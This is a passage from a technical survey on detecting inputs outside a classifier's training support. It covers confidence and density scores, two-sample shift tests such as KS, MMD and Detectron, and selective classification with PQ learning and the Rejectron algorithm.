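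They found similar failures with text. On familiar kinds of text, a language model predicted with 96.3% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted about 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions, so it was no better than guessing at telling the two apart. The task was the same for the captions, though, so the model may have answered many of them correctly.

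Confidence is a weak score partly for numerical reasons. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that computers often round probabilities very close to 1 to exactly 1, so those probabilities can no longer be ranked. For a transformer on CIFAR-10, storing logits with 64 bits instead of 32 raised the AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949 for separating right answers from wrong ones.

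Combining features and outputs doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues added a Mahalanobis score to a confidence score, which improved results on textures for some networks but didn't consistently help on other collections. If an input outside the support has the same features as one inside it, the two also have the same output, because the network computes its outputs from those features.

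### Disagreement between models

Networks that make the same predictions on the training data may make different ones elsewhere, so some developers train several copies and flag the inputs on which their predictions differ. A common measure of disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy is 0 when a prediction is certain and about 0.693 when it splits evenly between two classes. If one of two copies gives class A 99% and the other gives class B 99%, the average is an even split, and the disagreement is about 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637. If both copies give each class 50%, the disagreement is zero, so the measure distinguishes inputs on which the copies conflict from inputs on which every copy is uncertain.

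Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, even though inputs outside the support can still occur. They tested this with a linear classifier that used fixed features to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and they approximated the full set of weights that fit the data. With more training data, these weights became more alike, and detection worsened until it was about the same as with a single model.

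Their argument is strongest for models whose weights the training data eventually determine, as in this experiment. It does not apply to an ideal method that keeps every rule that fits the data. In the earlier example, rules u and v agree throughout the training support, so this method would keep both, and they would still disagree in the gap however much training data was added. Real ensembles fall short of this ideal because similar networks can share the same errors, as Rocha and colleagues found.

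Jaeger and colleagues tried a substitute for an ensemble that needs less compute. They ran one network 50 times, with randomly chosen units switched off in each run. They expected disagreement between runs to be especially useful for new classes, but it had no clear advantage over other scores from the same runs.

### Estimated density

A generative model trained on the inputs alone can estimate the density p(x), and a detector can flag inputs where the estimate is low. An exact estimate would be zero everywhere outside the support, so the detector would flag every input there.

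Li and colleagues nevertheless argue that density is the wrong quantity, because the probability that an input comes from elsewhere depends on the ratio p(x | outside)/p(x), which p(x) alone does not determine. In their example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and outside inputs follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Flagging inputs with low training density gives an AUROC of 0.86. Flagging large values of x gives 0.92, because the outside distribution is to the right of the familiar one. But both densities are positive everywhere, so neither distribution has a gap in its support.

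They also object that density depends on how the inputs are measured. Changing the units from metres to centimetres, for example, changes every nonzero density. This objection too applies more to low density than to support shift, where the training density is zero and stays zero under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates.

The difference between low and zero density still causes problems in practice. Li and colleagues describe a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, and the breeds within each species are too, a model of breed frequency gives each dog breed one-hundredth of the probability of each cat breed. A threshold on this probability could therefore flag familiar dog breeds while accepting familiar cat breeds.

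Estimated densities can also be badly wrong outside the training data. Li and colleagues trained generative models of different sizes on photographs of faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. Beyond a certain point, models that gave new faces a higher likelihood were worse at detection. A large diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise, was trained on ImageNet and failed to recognise images from a separate texture collection as unfamiliar. It could often restore noisy versions of these images accurately, although none were in its training set. This extrapolation is useful for generating images, but it hides gaps in the training data.

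### Examples from outside and larger models

Like the noise training of Hein and colleagues, outlier exposure adds images on which the classifier should give every known class the same probability. The training loss is

L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α E_out[ℓ(f(x′), uniform)],

where ℓ is the cross-entropy and α sets the weight of the added images. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier in this way, with α = 0.5. Detection improved for most collections of new classes but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the added photographs. The method also had a cost: accuracy fell by more than 10% on images of the known classes from other sources or with added distortions. Training the classifier to be uncertain about a wide range of images had made it worse at recognising familiar objects in new conditions.

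Rashid and colleagues' approach of adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans into the extra class, since they resemble cups, but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A developer who can anticipate what the missing inputs will look like may do better to collect and label some of them.

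Larger models and broader pretraining help more consistently, though progress is slow. With a standard ImageNet network, 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD images passed the confidence threshold. With a very large transformer pretrained on images from the internet, 56.2% passed, or 44.8% when the score was the largest logit. Even for this transformer, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect, and the best practical detector did worse.

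Pretraining improves detection partly because the pretraining data cover some of the inputs missing from the training set. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that AUROC rose sharply for those pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, while their ordinary accuracy barely changed. ImageNet-OOD takes its photographs from this larger version, so these networks had already trained on similar images. The result shows that broad data can make detection easier, but not that the detector would recognise images that were also missing from pretraining.

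### Ink marks on skin photographs

Most of the evidence so far concerns new classes. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors on several benchmarks, one of which is much closer to a missing region of known classes. For that benchmark, they trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using 25,266 photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested whether detectors could recognise photographs with ink marks or colour charts. The possible diagnoses were the same as in training.

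For most methods, objects were easier to detect the more they resembled the training data, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Red ink, which resembles the colour of a lesion, was easier to detect than green, purple or black ink. For a detector based on the distance to the nearest training examples, the AUROC was about 0.86 for red ink and 0.70 for the other colours. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

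Across the skin benchmarks with real photographs, performance dropped between similar and dissimilar colours by an average of 7.1 percentage points for detectors that use hidden-layer features, but only 1.5 points for those that rely on the output or the last hidden layer. Even so, the best feature-based detector had an AUROC of 0.955 on colour charts in dissimilar colours, while no output-based detector exceeded 0.77. On ink in dissimilar colours, none of the 40 methods exceeded 0.75.

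The photographs with different colours of ink might also differ in other ways, so Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the charts while keeping their texture. The same pattern appeared for most methods. They also trained classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear as bright regions in chest X-rays, and added squares covering 1% of each test image. The Mahalanobis AUROC fell by an average of 6.31% when the squares changed from bright to dark. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, dark squares became easier to detect, and the AUROC fell by 4.28% when the squares changed from dark to bright. The effect therefore depends on the region the classifier uses for its task as well as on the squares.

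The Mahalanobis formula may explain this. Differences in colour tend to lie along directions in which the training features vary a lot, and Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of deviations in those directions. In the earlier example, a deviation along the wide feature counted for one-sixteenth as much as the same deviation along the narrow one. Measurements on the skin classifiers supported this explanation, with a rank correlation of 0.47 between the variance of a direction and how strongly it reflected the artefact's colour.

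Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions reduced the difference in detection for several feature-based methods. Anthony and colleagues found these directions using photographs of colour charts, and the correction also worked on ink, a new kind of object. The correction still required examples of unfamiliar objects in different colours. Randomly changing the colours of the training images was less reliable, and strong changes reduced ordinary accuracy by 5.5 points.

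Failing to detect these inputs can lead to more misclassifications, since the classifier's accuracy was about 20 points lower on photographs with purple ink and 9 points lower on those with black ink. The reported AUROCs may be somewhat too high, because each comes from the best of many detector settings, and a developer without labelled images from outside the training support would not know which setting to choose.

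### Should a detector flag familiar classes in new conditions?

Anthony and colleagues think a detector should flag an image of a lesion with an ink mark, even though one of the classifier's labels is correct for it. Many benchmarks do not count such inputs as outside. Krumpl and colleagues define outside inputs as those beyond the training support, but test only on classes absent from training. The "full-spectrum" benchmark used in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) goes further and counts familiar classes in new conditions as inside. A detector therefore loses points for flagging an unusual rendition of a dog, even if the training set contained no such renditions.

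What counts as outside can vary within a single study. In one test, *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts images of familiar classes from a set of unusual photographs as inside. In another, it labels sketches and newly collected photographs of familiar classes as a separate kind of outside data. The resulting scores measure different abilities, though neither choice is wrong in itself.

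One reason to flag inputs from new conditions is that nothing in the training data guarantees the answers there, but those answers may still be right. The standard Camelyon17 classifier was right on 78.3% of images from the unseen hospital. A detector that flagged all of these images would prevent about 22 wrong answers per 100 images but withhold about 78 right ones. The better a classifier generalises, the more right answers such a detector withholds. Li and colleagues add that developers deliberately design networks to ignore changes such as a shift in an object's position, so relying on the same networks' predictions to detect such changes makes little sense.

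Jaeger and colleagues propose to judge detectors by whether they flag wrong answers, regardless of where the input comes from. They argue that researchers usually justify detectors as protection against a classifier's errors but then test them on a different task. Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *TrustLoRA*, likewise want a detector to accept shifted inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and to reject both misclassified inputs and all new classes. They found this difficult. As they distorted CIFAR-10 images more severely, confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and familiar classes became harder to tell from new ones.

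Correctness is a better criterion for deciding whether to use an individual answer than whether the input lies inside the training support. But a developer can measure correctness only with labelled examples from the new conditions, and a detector that works on one set of errors may fail on another. Knowing that an input lies outside the training support is also useful when the answer is right, because it indicates what data to collect next.

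What to do with a flagged input depends on why it was flagged. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a corrupted image may need cleaning or discarding, while a new kind of input may call for retraining. They tested detectors on flipped images, butterflies, digits and other unfamiliar images, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The detectors' scores separated most of these from the familiar images, but the scores for different types of unfamiliar image overlapped so much that they gave little indication of the type.

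They also prove that different input distributions can produce the same distribution of scores. Moving probability between two groups of inputs that share a score changes the input distribution but not the distribution of scores, so no test based on the score can detect the difference. This construction only changes the frequencies of inputs that already occur in training, so it doesn't rule out detecting a support shift with a single score. For example, a score of 1 inside the support and 0 outside would catch every outside input, though it would not show why an input was missing from the training data.

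### What current benchmarks measure

Recent comparisons have not found a single best detector. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 methods on 56 ImageNet classifiers that shared an architecture but were trained differently, and no method was best for every classifier. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to 76.19%, the standard network's accuracy, and then fell slightly. Some techniques that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of training images, also make the features and logits of inputs inside and outside the training support more alike.

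*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores for detecting outside images. On convolutional networks, the energy and the largest logit did well when the outside images resembled the training images, while scores based on the geometry of the features did better on more distant images. On fine-tuned transformers, the best scores mostly measured how poorly the main directions of the training features could reconstruct an input's features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier could also predict a good shortlist of scores from how tightly the training classes clustered, without any outside images, but the predictions transferred well only between closely related convolutional networks.

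Both studies took their outside images from other collections, such as textures, handwritten digits or house numbers, so their rankings do not show which detector would recognise a missing breed of dog or a new microscope. On the full-spectrum benchmark, the best method in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* removes and rescales some of the network's internal activations before computing a score. But detectors score higher on that benchmark when they accept familiar classes in new conditions.

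Jaeger and colleagues ran one of the few comparisons that include missing subclasses. They calculated the error rate among the inputs accepted at each possible score threshold, then averaged these rates. A detector does well on this measure by rejecting inputs that the model gets wrong, whether or not those inputs are unfamiliar. The table shows the results for pretrained transformers, with lower values being better.

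| Test | Confidence | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Missing subclasses (BREEDS) | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| Missing subclasses (CIFAR-100) | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Unseen hospital (Camelyon17) | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| New classes (CIFAR-10 images, after training on CIFAR-100) | 23.8% | 21.9% |

Confidence did better than the Mahalanobis score in all three tests with familiar classes but slightly worse in the test with new classes. A ranking based on new classes can therefore be misleading for a classifier that will mostly receive new kinds of familiar classes. Even the BREEDS result is not a clean test of missing support, because the transformer had been pretrained on ImageNet, the source of the BREEDS images, and that pretraining may have included the subclasses that the later training left out.

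## Can a batch of new inputs reveal that coverage is missing?

A batch of new inputs can reveal that the data have changed even if no single input looks unfamiliar, but the standard tests cannot show that the change is a gap in coverage. The batch must also be large enough to include inputs from the missing region. If the out-of-training mass m is 1%, the chance that n independent inputs include none from that region is 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. A batch of 50 has about a 60% chance of including none, in which case it provides no direct evidence of the gap. If m is 20%, as in the example with inputs up to 1.25, 14 inputs are enough to bring that chance below 5%.

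Batches help because weak evidence from individual inputs adds up. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained a network on one collection of aerial photographs and used it on another with matching classes, where accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. Scores for single images separated the two collections poorly, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. Yet one of the batch tests had a high detection rate with batches of only 16 images, and most of the others improved as the batches grew to 64.

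### Testing whether two samples differ

A two-sample test compares a sample of training inputs with a batch of new ones. The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution. The tester reduces the difference between the samples to one number, the test statistic. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below a significance level chosen in advance, usually 5%, the tester rejects the null hypothesis. This level limits the rate of false alarms. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a real difference.

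For a single feature, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic,

Z = max |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|,

where F_p(z) and F_q(z) are the shares of training inputs and new inputs up to z. In the example with inputs up to 1.25, all the training inputs lie below 1 but only 80% of the new ones do, so Z is about 0.2. With a large training sample, a difference of this size is significant at the 5% level in a batch of about 50.

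With K features, the tester can run K separate KS tests and reject the null hypothesis only if the smallest p-value is below 5%/K. This Bonferroni correction keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%. Another option is to compare all features at once with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

where x and x′ are different training inputs, y and y′ are different new inputs, and the kernel k measures similarity. If the distributions are equal, the terms cancel except for chance variation. To find the p-value, the tester pools the samples, splits them again at random many times, and counts how often the statistic comes out at least as large.

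Both methods lose power when inputs have thousands of features, so testers usually reduce the number of features first. They may project images onto a few directions, compress them with a neural network, or use the class probabilities from the classifier already in use. This dimension reduction can hide a gap in coverage, because many different inputs end up with the same reduced features. Suppose the classifier that learned odd and even from the digits 0 to 3 gives every 4 the same output as a 1. A test on its outputs could not distinguish new 4s from additional 1s, and it would find no change if the 1s became rarer by the same amount.

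### Training a classifier to separate old inputs from new

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn the comparison into a classification task. The tester labels training inputs 0 and an equal number of new inputs 1, shuffles them, and splits them into two parts. A classifier learns from the first part to predict which sample an input came from, and its accuracy on the second part is the test statistic. Under the null hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution, the accuracy should be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) for n held-out inputs. With 1,000 held-out inputs, an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level.

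In the example with inputs up to 1.25, the best possible classifier labels everything beyond 1 as new and everything else as old. It correctly labels all the old inputs and 20% of the new ones, so its accuracy is 60%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximate formula for the test's power implies that about 153 held-out inputs give an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If the gap contains only 1% of the new inputs and nothing else has changed, the best possible accuracy is 50.5%, and an 80% chance of detection requires about 62,000 held-out inputs.

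That is far more than 299, because inputs from the region common to both samples add noise to the accuracy. Looking only at held-out inputs that the classifier labels as new can be more efficient. Under the null hypothesis, each of these is equally likely to be old or new, so if the classifier labels five inputs as new and all five are, the p-value is 1/32, or about 3%. With m = 1%, 500 new inputs in the held-out part would include about five from the gap. But the classifier must first locate the gap from the few examples in its own part of the data.

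### The experiments in *Failing Loudly*

In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared these approaches on handwritten digits (MNIST) and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They changed the test set by adding noise to the images, by rotating, moving and enlarging them, by altering them to mislead a classifier, or by removing images of one class. For most changes, they varied the strength and the share of images affected (10%, 50% or 100%). The table shows how often four of the methods detected a change at the 5% level, averaged over the simulated shifts.

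| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier separating old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The KS tests on class probabilities did best overall. They were designed for class-prior shift, but they also worked on other kinds of change, and they need no new model. The classifier trained to separate old images from new ones did poorly with 100 images or fewer, because half of them had to be used to train it.

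Changes that affected few images were hard to detect. When Rabanser and colleagues altered only 10% of the images, the best method detected the change in 25% of cases with batches of 100 images and 54% with batches of 1,000. A test can therefore miss a change even when the batch contains about 100 altered images.

These experiments tested each batch once, whereas developers may run a test every day. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on income records with 14 features. A popular index that compares histograms raised a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, but on fewer than two days with batches of 200. When Singh gradually added 20 years to the age feature, KS tests raised an alarm on up to 90% of the affected days. A classifier that separates old data from new raised an alarm on at most 46% of them, and MMD with default settings detected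 almost nothing. KS tests may have had an advantage because the change affected a single feature.

### Telling a gap from other changes

Rejecting the null hypothesis in a two-sample test shows only that the distributions differ. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) notes that MMD with a suitable kernel responds to any difference. Fang and colleagues point out that if some other shift is already present, existing two-sample tests should give a positive result whether or not the support has changed, so the tests cannot reveal even a very large support shift.

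One shift simulated in *Failing Loudly*, for example, removes images of the digit 0 from the test set. This leaves m at zero, because the training data still cover every kind of image in the batch. The best method nevertheless detected such removals in 70% of cases with 10,000 images. These detections were correct, since the class frequencies had changed.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest inspecting the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new sample. If the two samples are the same size, an ideal classifier gives an input x a probability of q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) of coming from the new sample. That probability is 1 in a gap, where p(x) = 0. But it is 99% for a kind of input that makes up 0.1% of the training distribution and 9.9% of the test distribution, and a classifier trained on a finite sample can't reliably tell the two cases apart.

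Inspection is still useful because it shows where to look. When Rabanser and colleagues tested the standard division of MNIST into training and test images, they unexpectedly found a difference. Many of the top-ranked images showed the digit 6, and the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right. The training set did contain sixes, and the difference did not harm accuracy. In another dataset, the training photographs showed objects from angles between 0 and 175 degrees and the test photographs from 180 to 355 degrees. The shift test detected this gap in viewing angles, but the classifier still performed well.

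A developer can also label the top-ranked inputs and check the classifier's answers on them. If m is 1%, a random sample of 100 inputs contains one from the gap on average, whereas the top 100 out of 10,000 could ideally all come from it. Rabanser and colleagues found that this check could separate harmful from harmless shifts with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs. To establish that coverage is missing, the developer must also search the training data for similar examples and find out how those data were produced.

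Some methods try to identify the type of shift. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) presents DetectShift, which tests separately for changes in the inputs, the labels, the labels given the inputs, the inputs given the labels, and the joint distribution of input-label pairs. It requires some labelled examples from the new setting. When Maia Polo and colleagues changed only the class frequencies in image and product review datasets, four of the tests detected a change, while the test for the inputs given the labels correctly did not. A developer can use such results to choose a remedy that fits the type of shift.

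DetectShift measures each change by a Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the inputs, this is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over the test distribution. Maia Polo and colleagues assume that the test support lies within the training support, because otherwise the divergence is not well defined. In the example with inputs up to 1.25, the ratio is infinite for inputs above 1, which makes the divergence infinite. The software would normally return a finite number, because it estimates the ratio with a classifier whose probabilities stay below 1, so the gap would look like a strong but ordinary change in the inputs. The measure for labels given inputs also fails, because DetectShift subtracts the divergence for the inputs from the divergence for the input-label pairs, and both are infinite.

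*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) reports that its method correctly identified changes in disease frequency in 85% of cases with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. The method distinguishes these changes from covariate shift, but covariate shift can occur with or without a gap in training coverage.

### Testing whether the training data settle the answers

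In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) come closer to the problem of missing coverage. They ask whether another classifier can do equally well on the training data but give different answers on the new batch. Rules u and v are an extreme example of such a pair, since they agree throughout the training support and disagree beyond it.

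The Detectron test trains new classifiers to fit the training labels while disagreeing with the deployed classifier on the batch. Each disagreement counts 1/(n + 1) as much as one correct training label, where n is the size of the batch. With ten new inputs, disagreeing on all of them counts 10/11 as much as one correct training label, so fitting the training data has priority. The test trains up to five classifiers in turn, each focusing on the inputs where the previous ones all agreed with the deployed classifier. The test statistic is the share of the batch on which at least one new classifier disagrees with the deployed one.

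Flexible classifiers can also disagree on some familiar inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure 100 times on held-out batches from the training distribution, and raise an alarm only if disagreement on the new batch exceeds the 95th percentile of these results. A second version compares how evenly the classifiers' average prediction is spread over the classes. The table shows how often this version and two older methods detected a shift at a 5% false alarm rate.

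| Data | New inputs | KS tests on class probabilities | Classifier separating old from new | Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen hospital (Camelyon17) | 10 | 16% | 11% | 97% |
| Unseen hospital (Camelyon17) | 50 | 87% | 59% | 100% |
| Heart disease records | 10 | 13% | 15% | 45% |
| Heart disease records | 50 | 46% | 98% | 100% |
| Newly collected CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 7% | 3% | 35% |
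| Newly collected CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 12% | 4% | 92% |

The Detectron's lead over the two older methods was larger with 10 inputs than with 50 on the hospital images and the heart disease records, but smaller on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The Detectron also quickly raised an alarm when Ginsberg and colleagues trained a model only on light-skinned celebrities and then tested it on people with darker skin, a case close to a missing region. But the sampling limit still applies to the Detectron, because with m = 1%, a batch of ten has a 90% chance of containing nothing from the gap.

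An alarm from the Detectron suggests that the training data do not determine the labels of the new inputs, but the deployed classifier may still be right. The test can also miss errors if the available classifiers are too simple. Suppose each has a single cut-off, which the training data place at 0.5. None can then change its answer for inputs above 1 without mislabelling many training inputs, so the test finds no disagreement there even if the deployed classifier is wrong about every input above 1.

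*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) improves this approach for problems with more than two classes by correcting the loss that rewards disagreement. The correction raised the detection rate at every batch size on heart disease records with five levels of severity. The Detectron also needs the training data while the classifier is in use, which can conflict with privacy rules. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*. They learn a distribution over the classifier's outputs during training, then measure how far samples from it disagree with the usual prediction.

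Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, compared 15 existing methods with a new disagreement test on 14 datasets, using batches of 128 inputs. The models were pretrained on millions of synthetic tables and made predictions from a training set supplied as input. MMD flagged an average of 94% of the batches from the seven datasets where accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. But it also flagged essentially every batch from five of the seven datasets where accuracy fell less or rose.

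With the better of two models, the disagreement test detected at least 99% of batches from six of the seven harmful datasets and 71% from the other. But it also flagged essentially every batch from two of the harmless datasets. These figures may slightly overstate the test's performance, because Nguyen and colleagues used known shifted data to choose a training setting for each dataset, although a fixed setting gave similar average results.

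No test based only on features can perfectly track how much a shift hurts accuracy. If the correct label for each input stays the same, accuracy depends only on how much probability falls on inputs that the model gets wrong. A test on features also responds to changes among inputs that the model gets right. Separating harmful changes from harmless ones requires knowing where the model is wrong, and nobody can measure that in a region missing from the training data without new labels.

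## When should a classifier decline to answer?

A classifier should decline to answer when rules that fit its training data equally well give different labels for an input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) turns this principle into an algorithm with a guarantee for any pair of training and test distributions, provided the same labelling rule applies to both. The algorithm needs unlabelled test inputs, and running it exactly is infeasible for most kinds of classifier.

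### Confidence thresholds

A selective classifier consists of an ordinary classifier h and a set S of inputs. It returns h(x) if x is in S and declines to answer otherwise. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. S is usually the set of inputs on which the confidence exceeds some threshold.

If the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the held-out data, a developer can choose this threshold with a guarantee on the error rate. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) did this for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.92% accuracy. The method tries a fixed list of thresholds on labelled held-out images and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate for each. Among the thresholds whose limit is at most 5%, it picks the one that accepts the most images. The limits allow for the number of thresholds tried, so they all hold at once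 with 95% probability. With 1,000 labelled images and the entropy of the class probabilities as the score, the classifier answered 84.82% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong.

Gogulapati notes that this certificate does not extend to distribution shift. In the example with inputs up to 1.25, suppose a threshold accepts 85% of inputs below 1, with an error rate of 2% among them, and the classifier is confident about every input above 1 but right about only half of them. Out of 1,000 inputs in use, it answers 680 below 1 and gets about 14 wrong, and it answers all 200 above 1 and gets about 100 wrong. The error rate among answered inputs is 13%, although the certified limit was 5%.

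*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that selective classifiers become "over-confidently wrong" under shift, in tests that included Camelyon17's unseen hospital. According to *Know When to Abstain* (2025), few studies of selective classification consider distribution shift, and those that do mostly look at new classes. A better score may reduce the errors, but it can't restore the guarantee if the developer fixes S before seeing any inputs from the gap.

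### PQ learning

PQ learning takes its name from P and Q, the training and test distributions of the inputs. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, and returns a classifier h and a set S. An unknown rule f, from a known class C, gives the correct label for every input in both distributions. For any P, any Q and any f in C, the result must satisfy

P_q(x is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x)) + P_p(x is not in S) ≤ ε

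with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term is the share of all test inputs that the classifier answers wrongly. The second is the rejection rate on the training distribution, which stops the learner from avoiding errors by declining everything.

A user would prefer a limit on how many test inputs the classifier declines, but no learner can promise one in general. If all test inputs lie outside the training support, and rules that fit the training data disagree about them, the classifier has to decline nearly all of them to avoid errors. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore prove a limit that depends on how far apart the distributions are:

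test rejection rate ≤ training rejection rate + TV(p, q).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same region. In the example it is 0.2, because the region above 1 has probability 0.2 in the test distribution and 0 in the training distribution. A classifier that declines 4.5% of inputs from the training distribution therefore declines at most 24.5% of test inputs.

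The total variation distance is at least the out-of-training mass m, but it can be large even when m is zero. For example, the two normal distributions with means 0 and 5 have the same support, so m is zero, but the distance between them is about 0.99. The classifier could therefore decline almost everything and still be within the limit.

Goldwasser and colleagues also limit how often the classifier declines to answer where the training and test distributions overlap. If the test density there is at most Λ times the training density, the share of all test inputs that lie in the overlap and get no answer is at most Λ times the training rejection rate. In the example, Λ is 0.8 and the training rejection rate is 4.5%, so at most 3.6% of test inputs lie below 1 and get no answer. Adding the 20% of test inputs that lie in the gap brings the limit to 23.6%.

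### The Rejectron algorithm

Rejectron is a PQ learner that takes n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs. It works as follows:

1. Train h to make as few errors as possible on the training examples. It makes none, because f is in C and the labels contain no noise.
2. Search C for a classifier c that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on as many still-answered test inputs as possible. The score of c is the share of test inputs on which they disagree, minus n + 1 times the share of training examples on which they disagree.
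3. If the best score is at most ε, stop. Otherwise, decline all inputs on which c and h disagree, including future ones, and return to step 2.

Disagreeing on a single training example carries a penalty of (n + 1)/n, which is more than the total reward for disagreeing on every test input. The chosen c therefore fits all the training labels. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The Detectron test for harmful shift uses a similar weighting.

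The limit on errors holds because the true rule f is one of the candidates for c. If h answered more than a fraction ε of the test inputs incorrectly, f would disagree with h on those inputs and agree with it on every training example. The search would then find f, or something that scores at least as well, and continue. Rejectron never declines a training example, so with enough data it will rarely decline new inputs from the same distribution.

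Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the problem with intervals on a line, where f gives the label 1 between two unknown endpoints and 0 everywhere else. In one example, the training inputs run from 0 to 1, the test inputs run from 0 to 1.25, and every training input above 0.6 has the label 1. The interval might end at 1 or continue to 1.25. If h ends it at 1, a candidate that ends it at 1.25 disagrees with h on 20% of the test inputs and on no training examples, so Rejectron declines everything above 1. It does the same if all training labels are 0, because the interval could lie entirely above 1.

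Now suppose the training labels are 1 between 0.3 and 0.5 and 0 elsewhere. An interval has no breaks, so every input above 1 must have the label 0. The candidates all agree there, so Rejectron correctly answers all of these inputs even though they lie outside the training support. It declines only where the training data and the class C together do not determine the label. But its answers depend on C containing the true rule. If the true rule had a second interval of 1s above 1, Rejectron would mislabel every input in that interval.

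A variant called URejectron does not use the labels. It looks for two classifiers in C that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and declines where they disagree. Developers can combine it with any separately trained classifier, including one with more than two classes, but it may decline more than necessary. For example, if the training labels are 1 only between 0.3 and 0.5, it would still decline inputs above 1, because an interval above 1 and an empty interval both label every training input 0 but disagree on test inputs inside the first interval.

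### Why the learner needs unlabelled test inputs

Without test inputs, the learner must choose S in advance. For intervals, this makes the guarantee impossible even inside the training range. Suppose all 10,000 training labels are 0. A short interval of 1s could still lie between two neighbouring training inputs, and the test distribution could put all its probability there. To be safe, the learner would have to decline every input between neighbouring training inputs, which would include nearly all new inputs from the training distribution.

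The learner can use unlabelled test inputs to decline only in those gaps between training inputs that contain an unusually large share of the test inputs, and answer 0 elsewhere. Any interval of 1s that avoids the training inputs fits within a single gap, so if each gap where the learner answers contains at most a share ε of the test inputs, the error is at most ε.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that something similar could have happened with lung scans. A classifier trained before 2019 might have classified individual scans of Covid patients as normal, even though many similar scans together would have looked suspicious. But an algorithm that looks for such clusters needs a batch of scans. When answers are needed immediately, they suggest running this algorithm after the classifier has answered, for example once a day, and sending the flagged cases to a person.

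### How much data the guarantee requires

The amount of data depends on the VC dimension d of the class C. This is the largest number of points that the rules in C can label in every possible way. For intervals it is 2, because an interval can give two points any labels but cannot label three points 1, 0, 1 in order. Goldwasser and colleagues define

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

and prove that Rejectron, run with ε = ε*, wrongly answers at most 2ε* of test inputs and declines at most ε* of inputs from the training distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ.

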